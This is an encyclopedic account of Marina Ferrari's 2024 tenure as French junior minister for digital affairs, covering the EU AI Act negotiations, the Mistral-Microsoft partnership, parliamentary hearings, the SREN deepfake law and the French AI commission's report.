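# Marina Ferrari as French secretary of state for digital affairs, February to September 2024

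## The office Marina Ferrari took over in February 2024

Marina Ferrari (born in Aix-les-Bains in 1973) is a French politician of the Democratic Movement (MoDem), a centrist party allied with President Emmanuel Macron. From 8 February to 21 September 2024 she was secretary of state for digital affairs under Prime Minister Gabriel Attal, and she has been minister of sports since October 2025. Her seven months in the digital post were busy ones for artificial intelligence policy. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. A commission of experts made recommendations to the French government on AI, and a summit in Seoul prepared for the one France was to host the following winter. Ferrari had a part in all of this, though often a smaller one than might be expected from her title.

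Ferrari had entered the National Assembly in June 2022 as deputy for Savoie's first constituency, and sat on its finance committee until 2023. Her earlier career was mostly local. Her declaration to the HATVP, the authority that monitors the interests of French public officials, lists a vice-presidency of the Savoie departmental council until 2021, a seat on the town council of Aix-les-Bains and, from November 2020, the leadership of the departmental MoDem. She was also administrative and human resources manager at Lunabee Studio from January 2019 to June 2022. A speaker's biography from Paris Blockchain Week describes Lunabee as a Chambéry start-up that makes phone applications, and says she spent her career mostly "in the digital field". That overstates her digital experience, at least for the years in the declaration, though she had worked at a small technology company.

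### Rank and powers

Macron appointed Ferrari by the *Décret du 8 février 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (Présidence de la République, 2024). The decree placed her under Bruno Le Maire, minister of the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty", and she attended cabinet only for matters within her portfolio. Secretary of state is the lowest rank in a French government. Her predecessor, Jean-Noël Barrot, had ranked one step higher, as a *ministre délégué* (minister delegate), according to the French government's list of the previous cabinet. Ministers delegate faced the same restriction on cabinet attendance, which made the post's demotion less significant.

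The full list that the Présidence de la République (2024) issued that evening combined two rounds of appointments, on 11 January and 8 February, and the digital post was filled only in the second. Barrot moved to European affairs. Between the two rounds, while EU governments were settling their positions on the AI Act, the Attal government had no junior minister for digital affairs, and Le Maire's ministry was responsible for the file.

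The decree defines Ferrari's field in three words, "chargée du numérique". In French practice, a junior minister of this kind has no ministry of her own, so she works on what the full minister leaves to her and relies on his departments. The minutes of her first parliamentary hearing, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2024), show her on 13 March defending the SREN bill, a text on securing and regulating the digital space that deputies had already examined the previous autumn. One deputy noted that she had signed an agreement with the operator Orange the day before to speed up fibre connections in the towns furthest behind. Barrot had told the same deputy in December that the state and Orange had reached an agreement. On 25 March she presented France's plan for the EU's "digital decade", which the Direction générale des Entreprises had drawn up, according to its *Présentation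 de la feuille de route de la France* (2024). She could sign, present, negotiate and answer for the government, but in each of these cases she was continuing work that others had begun.

Ferrari had even less control over AI policy. The President announced the large sums of money. *France 2030* (French government, 2023) records that at the VivaTech trade fair in June 2023 he announced 500 million euros for a handful of AI research and training centres, as part of a wider plan. Le Maire set the economic policy and spoke for it abroad. He and Barrot had represented France at the first AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, according to an Assemblée nationale document. In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l’occasion de l’ouverture du Hub* (2024), given at the opening of Google's AI hub in Paris a week after Ferrari's appointment, Le Maire complained that Europeans tended to regulate before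 innovating and promised to do the reverse. He added that people who begin by regulating an innovation generally have not mastered it.

The Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business and digital policy, held the administrative expertise. The organisation chart in the DGE's *Rapport d’activité 2024* (2024) places the coordinator of the national AI strategy there. Sylvie Retailleau, the research minister, was responsible for universities and laboratories, and Stanislas Guerini for modernising the state, including civil servants' use of AI. An AI commission led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion was already at work and would give its proposals to the President five weeks after Ferrari's arrival.

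In *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, a written question of October 2024, the deputy Philippe Latombe, who sat with Ferrari's own parliamentary group, recalled that many experts had criticised the practice of putting digital affairs under Bercy. They wanted a full ministry because the economic side of the subject, though essential, is only one part of it.

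### The handover speech and the open letter

Ferrari took over from Barrot on 12 February. *Lettre ouverte à Marina Ferrari, secrétaire d'État au numérique*, an open letter from the Société informatique de France, the country's learned society for computer science, quotes two passages from her speech. In one, she called on France to succeed in "deep tech", meaning companies built on recent scientific research, and in "green tech". She said this mattered for France's sovereignty and attractiveness, and would help deal with climate and energy problems. In the other, she said it was necessary both to secure the French digital sector for the coming decades and to let everyone in France learn to use new technologies in daily life.

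At the March hearing, Ferrari told deputies that she had stressed digital inclusion in the speech. Since 2021 the state had been paying to train helpers for people who struggle with online procedures. Ferrari put the number of helpers at a little over 18,000, against a target of 20,000, and said the difficulty was high turnover in these jobs.

The Société informatique de France wished her well and made three requests. It wanted less inequality in secondary school computing, so that every pupil learns some computing and can go on to work in the field, along with more resources for public courses after the baccalauréat. It asked for a national "house of computing and digital technology" to preserve the field's history and attract young people, especially young women. It also asked for more researchers and closer ties between universities and companies. The requests were reasonable but mostly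 outside Ferrari's remit, though she could lobby her colleagues for them. Nicole Belloubet, the education minister, was responsible for school teaching, and Retailleau for researchers' posts.

### The AI Act as it stood

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its basic idea is to regulate uses of AI in proportion to the harm they might do. CSNP's *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* (2024), an opinion from France's advisory commission on digital and postal affairs, sets out the four categories:

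- Prohibited uses are those contrary to European values, such as "social scoring", the rating of people by their conduct.
- High-risk uses include AI in critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and policing. The supplier has to pass a conformity assessment and obtain the CE mark before putting the system on the market.
- Limited-risk systems carry basic duties of transparency.
- Minimal-risk systems carry no additional duties.

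Once a high-risk system is on sale, national authorities supervise it with support from a new AI Office inside the Commission (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*, Euronews). France had not yet settled who would do this. In the CSNP's hearings, some people wanted an existing independent authority to coordinate the rest, and others wanted a new body, mainly because they feared that the data protection authority, the CNIL, would otherwise have too large a role.

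A scheme of this kind suits a program that sorts job applications much better than it suits a large language model, because the same model can sort applications, draft a contract or tutor a child, and its developer cannot know in advance which of these its customers will choose. The 2021 proposal had no provisions for such models. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the European Parliament added obligations for what were then called foundation models. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models and gives them their own chapter.

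That chapter sets two levels of obligation. Every developer of a general-purpose model must disclose some information, including about training data, and respect European copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and limit the dangers. The dividing line is the amount of computation used to train the model, set at 10^25 floating-point operations (roughly, elementary calculations). The CSNP estimated in January 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had reached it. If so, no French model had, and French objections to the threshold can only have concerned models that French companies still hoped to build.

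Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Before it became law, lawyers and officials had to finish the text, the 27 national ambassadors had to endorse it, and the Parliament and the ministers had to adopt it formally. Under the timetable foreseen in February 2024, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv, the act would enter into force 20 days after publication, and the prohibitions would apply six months later. The duties on general-purpose models would apply after one year and most of the rest after two, while high-risk systems that already need outside certification under other EU laws would have three years.

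### France against the rules on models

The French government objected to the act's chapter on models well before the final negotiations. At VivaTech in June 2023, Macron said the worst outcome would be for Europe to invest less than the United States and China and regulate more. Le Maire warned at the same event that Europeans would end up regulating American technologies, according to Tech Monitor. Barrot called the Parliament's version of the act "excessive" in a Politico interview summarised in AI Business' article *France*. He worried that European companies would be unable to develop systems like ChatGPT.

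This became a formal position in November. On the 17th, Macron told a start-up event that the law should regulate "the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The next day, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper to the other governments, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

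Italy, France and Germany's 2023 paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* accepts the act as a whole but rejects binding rules for foundation models. The three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a technical sheet that each developer would publish. It might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU could devise penalties after a further impact assessment. The three governments also opposed any "two-tier approach", meaning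 heavier duties for some models than for others.

The governments' main argument was that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. This has some merit, since the original proposal followed the same logic and the governments could fairly say that nobody had yet tried out rules for models that were changing so fast. But the argument leaves out the company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model. That company would bear all the duties of a high-risk supplier, though it can neither inspect the model's training nor repair its faults. The Parliament's negotiators made much the same point when, in Bertuzzi's account, they refused to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden to smaller firms. The model cards would have partly addressed this by passing information down the chain, but without penalties, much would have depended on the developers' good will.

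There was also a fairly open industrial motive. France wanted to protect Mistral AI, a start-up founded by former Meta and Google researchers, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Brussels Signal's *France throws hat into AI-rules ring* (2024) cites unnamed sources who said both companies had been lobbying their governments. It is hard to say how much the principle itself mattered, because Mistral's interests favoured the same policy. Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, made public later in February, made it harder to defend both the principle and the company's interests.

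The December agreement went against France on the main point by setting two tiers of binding rules. Three days later, in Toulouse, Macron said he thought it was "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He said Europe risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented, while the British would be free of the restrictions. If the law drove away leading companies, he added, Europeans would have to revisit it.

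French officials spent January trying to delay the ambassadors' vote and to assemble enough governments to win changes or block the text. Belgium, which then chaired the member states' meetings, offered the text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. France then lost its allies. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated in his coalition and gave up his objections on 30 January. Italy had no leading AI company to defend and preferred to avoid a public dispute while it was chairing the G7, where AI was a prominent topic. Bertuzzi adds that the French government was itself divided. The culture ministry wanted protection for authors and other rightsholders, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for law enforcement, so both opposed the economy ministry's critical line.

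On 2 February the ambassadors approved the act unanimously. France attached what it called "strict conditions": the application of the law should not hamper competitive European models or overload companies with high-risk duties, should balance transparency against trade secrets, and should include another look at the threshold for systemic risk.

Accounts differ on how much France had won. Bercy said that France had come round "because we have been heard", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. It had obtained regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), from the digital policy group Open Future, describes France as simply backing down on both the threshold, which France thought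 too low, and the copyright transparency rule, which it thought too broad. The second account seems more accurate. Agence Europe's own sources reported few late changes and none to the definition of systemic risk, and by Bertuzzi's account the binding articles had been closed to amendment since December. When Ferrari took office six days after the vote, the application of the act was still open, and the Commission had yet to issue about twenty pieces of secondary legislation for it.

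## Mistral, Microsoft and the adoption of the EU AI Act, February to May 2024

On 26 February 2024, eighteen days after Ferrari took office, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral AI. Microsoft would invest 15 million euros in the French start-up and offer Mistral's models to customers of its cloud computing service, Azure. The deal included Mistral's new top model, Mistral Large. Mistral did not publish this model's weights, the numerical parameters that others need to run a model themselves. It had published those of its first model, as Euronews (2024) pointed out. Microsoft nonetheless praised Mistral's "commitment to fostering the open-source community".

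Microsoft's investment in Mistral was small, and its legal form was unclear for a day or two. A Microsoft spokesperson first said the company had taken no stake. Microsoft then explained that the money would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to the Reuters report *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (Coulter, 2024).

### The charge against France

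Microsoft's agreement with Mistral drew criticism because of its timing. Only 24 days earlier, France had stopped resisting the AI Act, after arguing all winter that strict rules on models would crush European companies such as Mistral. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, told Reuters that this argument now looked like "a front for an American-influenced big tech lobby". She also asked the European Commission for an explanation, according to the Dutch trade paper Computable. Other members demanded an investigation into Microsoft's growing power, according to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission said on the Tuesday that it was analysing the agreement as part of a wider look at competition in generative AI.

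A French finance ministry official, whom Reuters did not name, denied that the government had known about the partnership while the act was being written, saying it had learned of the deal only when it became public. The official called the deal "great news" for a young French company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied to the critics on X the next day. He described the deal as a reselling agreement, one of several planned, and said that Mistral remained an independent European company.

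In June, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied fiercely for looser rules. This is hard to dispute, since "some months" before late February must include at least part of the final fight over the text. Mistral's managers therefore knew of talks that the lawmakers they were lobbying would have liked to know about. The overlap does not show whether they told anyone in the French government. A start-up has ordinary commercial reasons to keep such talks quiet, even from friendly ministers. The only other evidence is the word of an anonymous official whose ministry had an interest in the answer.

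### Ferrari's defence of the deal

Ferrari gave her own answer in the National Assembly, in an exchange that the official journal published on 6 March. Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's party and vice-chair of the CSNP, asked what she thought of Mistral's "renunciation" of open source and of the deal with Microsoft. The question was friendly. Clapot also hoped that European training data would teach AI systems that Clément Ader, not the Wright brothers, had invented the aeroplane.

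The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024) gives the exchange in full. Ferrari began by saying that Microsoft had allied itself with OpenAI and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, while France had no giant able to finance such work. Its engineers had still built models among the best in the world, she said, naming LightOn, Photoroom and Poolside alongside Mistral. She argued that Mistral had renounced nothing, because its development model had been "hybrid" from the start, partly open source and partly commercial. She added that Microsoft had until then been hard for such companies to reach, and that Mistral planned to develop many distribution channels, which would give Europe a place in large models and reduce the risk of economic concentration.

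The claim about the hybrid model holds up fairly well, and Clapot's word "renunciation" was too strong. Mensch told Le Monde that Mistral had started with open models because free distribution spreads them widely and creates demand, and that it had had a commercial side from the outset. In The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024), he says more open models are coming but asks for patience, because the company has only about 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips to train them on. Goldman (2025) reports in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that Mensch was stressing open source again a year later, this time to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek.

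But this defence of Mistral is less effective as a defence of the government. If the company had always planned to sell closed models, then French officials who asked for lighter rules in the name of openness were also asking for lighter rules for closed models. The paper that France had circulated with Germany and Italy in November 2023 was explicit about this, as it would have exempted all foundation models, open or closed, from binding rules.

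Ferrari's point about concentration depends on which market is meant. According to the finance ministry official, Azure had until then offered OpenAI's models on an exclusive basis, so a second supplier meant more choice among models. Mistral also told a hearing at the Paris city hall that it wanted to sell through every cloud provider (City of Paris, 2025). In the cloud computing market, however, every customer who reaches Mistral through Azure is also a Microsoft customer. Digital Watch's *Concerns raised by French MPs over Mistral AI-Microsoft partnership* reports that French members of parliament worried about this and about sending data to a company outside the EU. Sifted's *Mistral's deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024) cites critics who thought the deal would reinforce the status quo. Ferrari did not discuss the cloud market in her answer.

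In *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, an analysis for the French institute IRIS, Bourgeot argued that a company of just over thirty people had built models to rival those of the American giants, but then had to turn to one of them because Europe offered too little funding and too small a market. Ferrari might have accepted that account, but she had called the result good news, while Bourgeot called it a strategic setback for Europe.

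### The hearing of 13 March

The subject came up again a week later, when Ferrari appeared before the Assembly's committee on culture and education. The AI commission had delivered its report to Macron that morning, and the European Parliament adopted the AI Act the same day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The committee had called her in connection with the *États généraux de l'information*, a national consultation on the news media, and most of the deputies' questions were about the press, authors and disinformation.

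Maxime Minot, of the right-wing party Les Républicains, said that France had fought the act into February, apparently to protect Mistral and on the advice of one of Ferrari's predecessors. He evidently meant Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs who had joined the company. Minot said that Mistral was now selling a closed model with Microsoft. He found it unacceptable that private interests had used France's position in this way and that public money had paid for part of the lobbying, notably through the public investment bank Bpifrance. He asked exactly what kind of public funding Mistral had received.

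According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation* (2024), Ferrari replied that she had already spoken very clearly about Mistral in the press and that Minot's words did not fit the case at all. She said France had supported an "open" approach in the negotiations so that European models could benefit from a community of developers and from open data. She would not advocate for one company, she said, but Mistral had announced its hybrid model when it was founded, and the recent news concerned the commercial half. She added that people should be pleased to have a French company among the best three in the world instead of attacking it. She did not say whether there had been any public funding, or how much, and did not address the point about her predecessor, although she could have answered both with facts.

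### What the act gives open models

The final text favours open models, though less than the dispute would suggest. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture public, need not provide the documentation or the information for other companies, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

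Mistral Large, as a closed model, gains nothing from the open-source exemption. Bourgeot noted the irony that the concessions to France and Germany had mainly concerned open source and so might one day help Mistral's open competitors. The exemption also counts against the most serious version of van Sparrentak's charge, because Microsoft would have had little reason to seek it for a closed model sold on Azure. It does not rule the charge out, since France had asked for much more than it got, such as a higher threshold for systemic risk, which would have helped both open and closed models.

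### Authors, publishers and training data

Several deputies asked how authors and newspapers would be paid. Julie Lechanteux, of the far-right Rassemblement national, mentioned the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and compared AI developers with the platforms that had taken the press's advertising revenue. Emmanuelle Anthoine, of Les Républicains, asked whether France should extend "neighbouring rights" to AI. Since a 2019 law, these rights have let press publishers claim payment from platforms that reuse their articles.

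Ferrari answered Lechanteux that many models ran on American data, so it mattered culturally that French and European models learn from French and European data. Her economic argument was that this data had value, and that somebody would have to organise "a kind of marketplace" where rights holders, authors and database users could agree on fair payment. She thought this was best done at the European level. She could not yet say how it would work, and referred the deputies to that morning's report.

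The act does not create such a market. Since 2019, EU copyright law has let companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not expressly objected. The AI Act obliges developers to identify and respect those objections, and the public summary should help rights holders find out whether a developer has used their work. Neither rule entitles anybody to payment. A publisher can refuse consent, and perhaps sell it, but it has to find the buyer and agree a price itself. Ferrari's marketplace would therefore have needed either new law or a great many private contracts, and she proposed neither. When she came to neighbouring rights, she moved straight on to the labelling of AI content, so she did not answer Anthoine's question either.

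### Labels and watermarks

Géraldine Bannier, from Ferrari's party, had raised a practical problem with labels. If an AI system watermarks an article, somebody can still copy the text into a new document without the watermark.

Ferrari largely agreed. She described watermarking as a sort of digital tattoo that separates synthetic content from the rest, but said visible marks are not always robust, because people can break them or copy the content without them. Newer cryptographic methods tie the mark to the pixels of an image or the sound print of a recording, but these methods belonged to the companies that had developed them and were not open source. She said work on a common standard, which the act encouraged, was urgent. This was her most technical answer of the afternoon and one of her better ones, though marks in pixels and sound would not help with Bannier's example, which was plain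 text.

Article 50 of the act deals with the problem in two ways. Companies that supply systems for generating text, images, sound or video must give the output a machine-readable mark, using a method that is robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves them a good deal of room. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person, object or event, must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper whose editors check AI-written articles may therefore publish them without a visible label. The deputies feared that newsrooms would mass-produce AI text, and this part of the act will not prevent that.

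### Health data, energy and disinformation

Philippe Berta, also from her parliamentary group, asked about the collection and protection of health data. Ferrari expected generative AI to affect health and justice most. She said she wanted easier access to health data for training models, though she understood why citizens were afraid of it. If access were eased, the data would "obviously" be stored on a sovereign cloud, one under French or European control. She described SecNumCloud, France's certification scheme for such clouds, as safer than other European countries' practices, and she wanted the EU to adopt it. Talks with the partners were "intense". On 22 March she announced further support for French and European cloud services in a government press release.

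She mentioned energy only briefly, in reply to a question about climate disinformation. She said that AI computing uses a lot of electricity, that new technologies might reduce the need, and that developing nuclear power in France would help to meet it. She did not estimate the demand or say when new reactors could supply it.

Much of the remaining discussion was about platforms. Ferrari called the fight against manipulated information one of her priorities and relied mainly on the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess the risks they create and act on illegal content. She was cautious about ending online anonymity because, in her view, it does not exist, since investigators can already trace offenders. Asked how many moderators worked in French, she said there were 687 at TikTok, 250 at Snapchat, 226 at Meta and 52 at X. She declined to support a special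 role for the media regulator, Arcom, against climate disinformation, preferring to treat false information as a whole.

Ferrari did not answer other questions about the AI Act. Isabelle Périgault, of Les Républicains, asked whether France would have a seat on the panel of scientists advising the EU's new AI Office, and what role the cultural industries would have in applying the law. The committee's chair, Isabelle Rauch, had hoped to hear more about France's "major role" in the negotiations and the changes needed in national law. Ferrari ended by inviting the deputies to think of her as their "hub" for digital matters.

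### The Council's vote of 21 May

The member states' ministers still had to approve the act. They did so unanimously on 21 May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024). Petra De Sutter, the Belgian minister for telecommunications, called it a historic day, in the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024). The act was on the list of items that ministers adopt without discussion, together with reforms of the electricity and gas markets. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2024) do not name France's representative.

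France attached a written statement in which it welcomed the act as the first building block of AI regulation in the world and asked that it be applied in a way that left room for European innovation. France also recalled the Commission's promises of 2 February, which dealt with mostly the same issues as the conditions France had set that day. The most concrete promise was a template for the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data.

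The government's tone had softened since December, but its statement shows where it expected to pursue its concerns. A detailed template would help authors find their works, while a loose one would protect Mistral and its competitors. Austria also attached a statement, but with the opposite complaint, that the exceptions for police use of facial recognition and similar technology in public places were too broad.

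### The SREN law and deepfakes

On the same day, Macron signed a French law for which Ferrari could claim more credit, at least for its last stage. This was the SREN law (*Loi n° 2024-449 du 21 mai 2024*, Journal officiel, 2024), which she had inherited from Barrot as a bill. When she took over, deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text in a joint committee, and on 13 March she told the culture committee that she hoped they would succeed. The final text was before the Assembly on 10 April, and the Constitutional Council gave its decision on 17 May.

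At the hearing she had presented the bill mostly as a protection for ordinary users. It would set up a filter against fraudulent text messages. By her figures, cybercrime had affected eighteen million people in France the year before, and half of them had lost money. The bill would also require pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages. Hosting companies that failed to remove child sexual abuse material within 24 hours of an official request would risk a fine of 250,000 euros, and their managers a year in prison. She did not mention the provisions on deepfakes, the part of the law most closely concerned with AI.

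French criminal law already punished anyone who published a montage of a person's words or image without consent. An image that a computer generated from nothing, with no existing photograph or recording to alter, fell outside the definition of a montage, as the government explained in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale. The SREN law closes this gap. The French Ministry of Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), a circular to courts and prosecutors, sets out the two offences:

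| | General deepfakes (Article 226-8) | Sexual deepfakes (Article 226-8-1) |
|---|---|---|
| When publication without consent is a crime | If the fake is neither obvious nor labelled | Always, even if obvious or labelled |
| Maximum penalty when published online | Two years in prison, 45,000 euros | Three years in prison, 75,000 euros |

A court can also suspend the accounts that an offender used, for up to six months, or a year for a repeat offence. The platform must then block them or face a fine of up to 75,000 euros. The new offence for sexual deepfakes applies to acts committed since 23 May 2024, and prosecutors can still pursue earlier cases under the general article.

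The law firm Hogan Lovells asked whether these provisions would conflict with the AI Act's rules on deepfakes. For most deepfakes the two are reasonably compatible, because a clear label satisfies the European duty of disclosure and also keeps the publisher outside the French offence. But someone who publishes a labelled sexual deepfake complies with the disclosure rule and still commits a crime in France. That seems right, since viewers can learn from a label that the image is false, but the label does little for the person in it. According to the government's written answer, the great majority of known deepfakes are sexual and mostly target women.

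The Centre Hubertine Auclert, a French centre for equality between women and men, has written that enforcement of the offence still needs strengthening and that many professionals who support victims know little about the legal remedies.

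## From the AI commission's report to training and funding, March to June 2024

The EU's AI Act regulates AI companies but leaves each government to decide how much to spend on AI and how to train people for it. Spending and training were the main subjects of *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, the report that the AI commission gave Macron on 13 March 2024. The government had set up the commission in September 2023. Its fifteen members, who all sat in a personal capacity, included Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of Mistral AI. The members and their staff held 600 hearings and received contributions from 7,000 people in an online consultation.

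### What the commission asked for

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, *AI* (2024) in its English version, makes 25 recommendations at a total cost of 27 billion euros over five years. That is a little over 5 billion a year, which the commission calculated as 0.3% of French public spending. The largest sums would go to a European industry for AI chips (7.7 billion), digital infrastructure and AI in public administration (5.5 billion), investment in digital companies and business transformation (3.6 billion), and health care (3 billion). Training would receive much less, with 1.2 billion to put AI into all higher education courses and introduce pupils to it at school, and 200 million for continuing vocational training. Public debates, including "AI cafés" where people could get to know the technology and discuss it, would cost 10 million.

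The commission proposed a 10-billion-euro "France & AI" fund for companies that would combine private equity from large firms with public support. It calculated that Americans were investing 20 times as much in AI as the French, and three or four times as much in proportion to wealth. In the longer run, it wanted to steer household savings towards innovation, for example by changing the tax on life insurance.

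To attract private data centres, the commission's report proposed that the state guarantee them a certain level of use and help with permits and electricity connections. It also proposed a tax credit to cover part of the cost of renting computing power for research, provided the data centre was in France. This condition would have kept the machines in the country but would not necessarily have favoured French suppliers, since an American cloud company with a data centre near Paris would also have qualified. According to the commission, three American companies had taken 80% of the growth in French cloud spending.

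The commission wanted the data protection authority to have a duty to consider innovation, a different board and more resources. It also wanted to abolish some of the prior authorisations that researchers need for health data. The 35 million euro technical infrastructure it proposed would bring AI developers together with the holders of cultural collections. Of the report's proposals, this is about the closest to the marketplace for data that Ferrari mentioned to deputies that afternoon.

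The commission's most ambitious proposals were for world governance of AI. A coalition of like-minded countries would found a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. An international fund with 500 million euros a year would pay for free and open AI services and independent research. Companies investing in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries. But a coalition without the United States or China would have had little influence over the leading developers, and the commission did not explain how to persuade either country to join.

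In the report's chapter on competition, the commission warns that money from the digital giants could amount to a form of control over model developers, even without a formal takeover. It cites OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google, but discusses only American developers. The omission of Mistral is awkward because Microsoft had announced its investment in the company two weeks earlier, and Mensch was on the commission. However, the investment was small, and the text may have been nearly finished by then.

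### Growth, jobs and catastrophic risk

The argument for spending so much depends on growth. The commission estimated that AI could raise France's annual GDP by 250 to 420 billion euros after ten years, roughly the value added of all French industry. It based this range on the effects of two earlier technologies. Productivity would grow 1.3 percentage points faster each year if AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points faster if it matched that of digital technology in the United States around 2000. Over ten years, these gains add up to about 14% and 8% of an economy of some 3 trillion euros. According to the report's summary, growth "could double", but the forecast without AI was 1.35% a year, so only the upper estimate would roughly double it.

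The commission also cited experiments. Customer service staff at one company became 25% more productive with an AI assistant, and in two other studies consultants and other highly qualified people gained 25% to 35% on typical tasks. These results make a large effect plausible, but they concern particular tasks, and the figure for the whole economy still comes from the analogies.

The commission allowed for a delay before AI raised productivity. It pointed out that early electric factories kept the central drive shaft of the water mill, and that productivity rose only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor. The commission expected generative AI to spread faster than electricity because it is easier to install. The extra growth would end once every firm had adopted the technology, unless AI also sped up invention, which the commission thought possible but would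 not quantify.

The commission expected most occupations to change, some to disappear and new ones to appear, with a generally favourable effect on national employment and no mass unemployment. But it warned that the speed of change would make it hard for individuals to move between jobs. This is one reason why training has a large place in its argument, though it does not have a large share of its budget.

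The commission was fairly dismissive of catastrophic risk. It answered "No" to the question of whether people should fear AI, adding that any tool requires vigilance. It divided the risks into errors and bias, malicious use, and effects on society, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. It regarded a threat to humanity's existence as hypothetical and thought such prospects should not dominate policy. It wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did, citing a RAND Corporation study from early 2024. That study tested the models of the time, so its result does not apply to more capable ones.

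The commission seems to have seen this difficulty, because it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and detect new risks early. But it set aside only 15 million euros out of 27 billion for evaluation of all kinds over five years. It was also careless with the opposing view, attributing the well-known 2023 warning about human extinction to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The warning came from a separate statement two months later.

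### Macron's announcements of 21 May

The commission wanted a new national strategy by the end of June 2024. Macron gave the government's main response on 21 May, when he received entrepreneurs, researchers and politicians at the Élysée on the eve of the VivaTech trade fair. According to *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024), he promised a new investment fund of a "significant" amount, a quarter of it from the state, but gave no total. Nine universities would receive 400 million euros, and the number of people trained in AI would rise from 40,000 to 100,000 a year. The Conseil national du numérique, an advisory body on digital policy, would receive 10 million euros for debates and AI cafés. The commission had recommended this sum for public debate, and it was the only recommendation that Macron clearly met in full.

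The French government's press release the next day, *L’IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d’innovation* (2024), names the nine "AI clusters", centres of research and teaching built around universities. They shared 360 million euros. Paris Sciences et Lettres received the most, 75 million, and four others received 20 million each. The government also opened calls for projects on cloud services and on the use of generative AI by businesses, and announced a programme to evaluate advanced AI. It put its total commitment to AI under France 2030, the state's investment plan, at nearly 2.5 billion euros, less than half of what the commission wanted for a single year.

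The clusters came out of the 500-million-euro competition that Macron had launched at VivaTech a year earlier, described in the French government's *Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023). In May 2024 he announced the winners, who would share 140 million euros less than the original amount.

Ferrari had little authority over this. The press release lists her office as one of six ministerial contacts. The commission had proposed a lead ministry for each recommendation but never named the secretary of state for digital affairs. It proposed Le Maire's ministry as sole or joint lead for about ten recommendations and other ministries for the rest. Ferrari's remaining role was mainly to explain the policy to parliament and businesses, and to support people with few digital skills.

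### Ferrari's answer to Paul Midy

She explained the training plans to the National Assembly the following week. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party who represents part of Essonne, south of Paris, praised the President's announcements and asked what the next steps would be, which gave her an easy opportunity to go through the measures. According to the Assembly's record, published on 29 May, the deputy Aurélien Pradié heckled Ferrari, claiming that she had written Midy's question herself.

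Ferrari began with schools, saying that the government had already revised the lower secondary curricula for technology and media education. Pupils in *troisième*, the last year of lower secondary school, would also start learning about AI, notably through Pix, an existing platform that tests and certifies digital skills. Ferrari credited Nicole Belloubet, the education minister, with the work.

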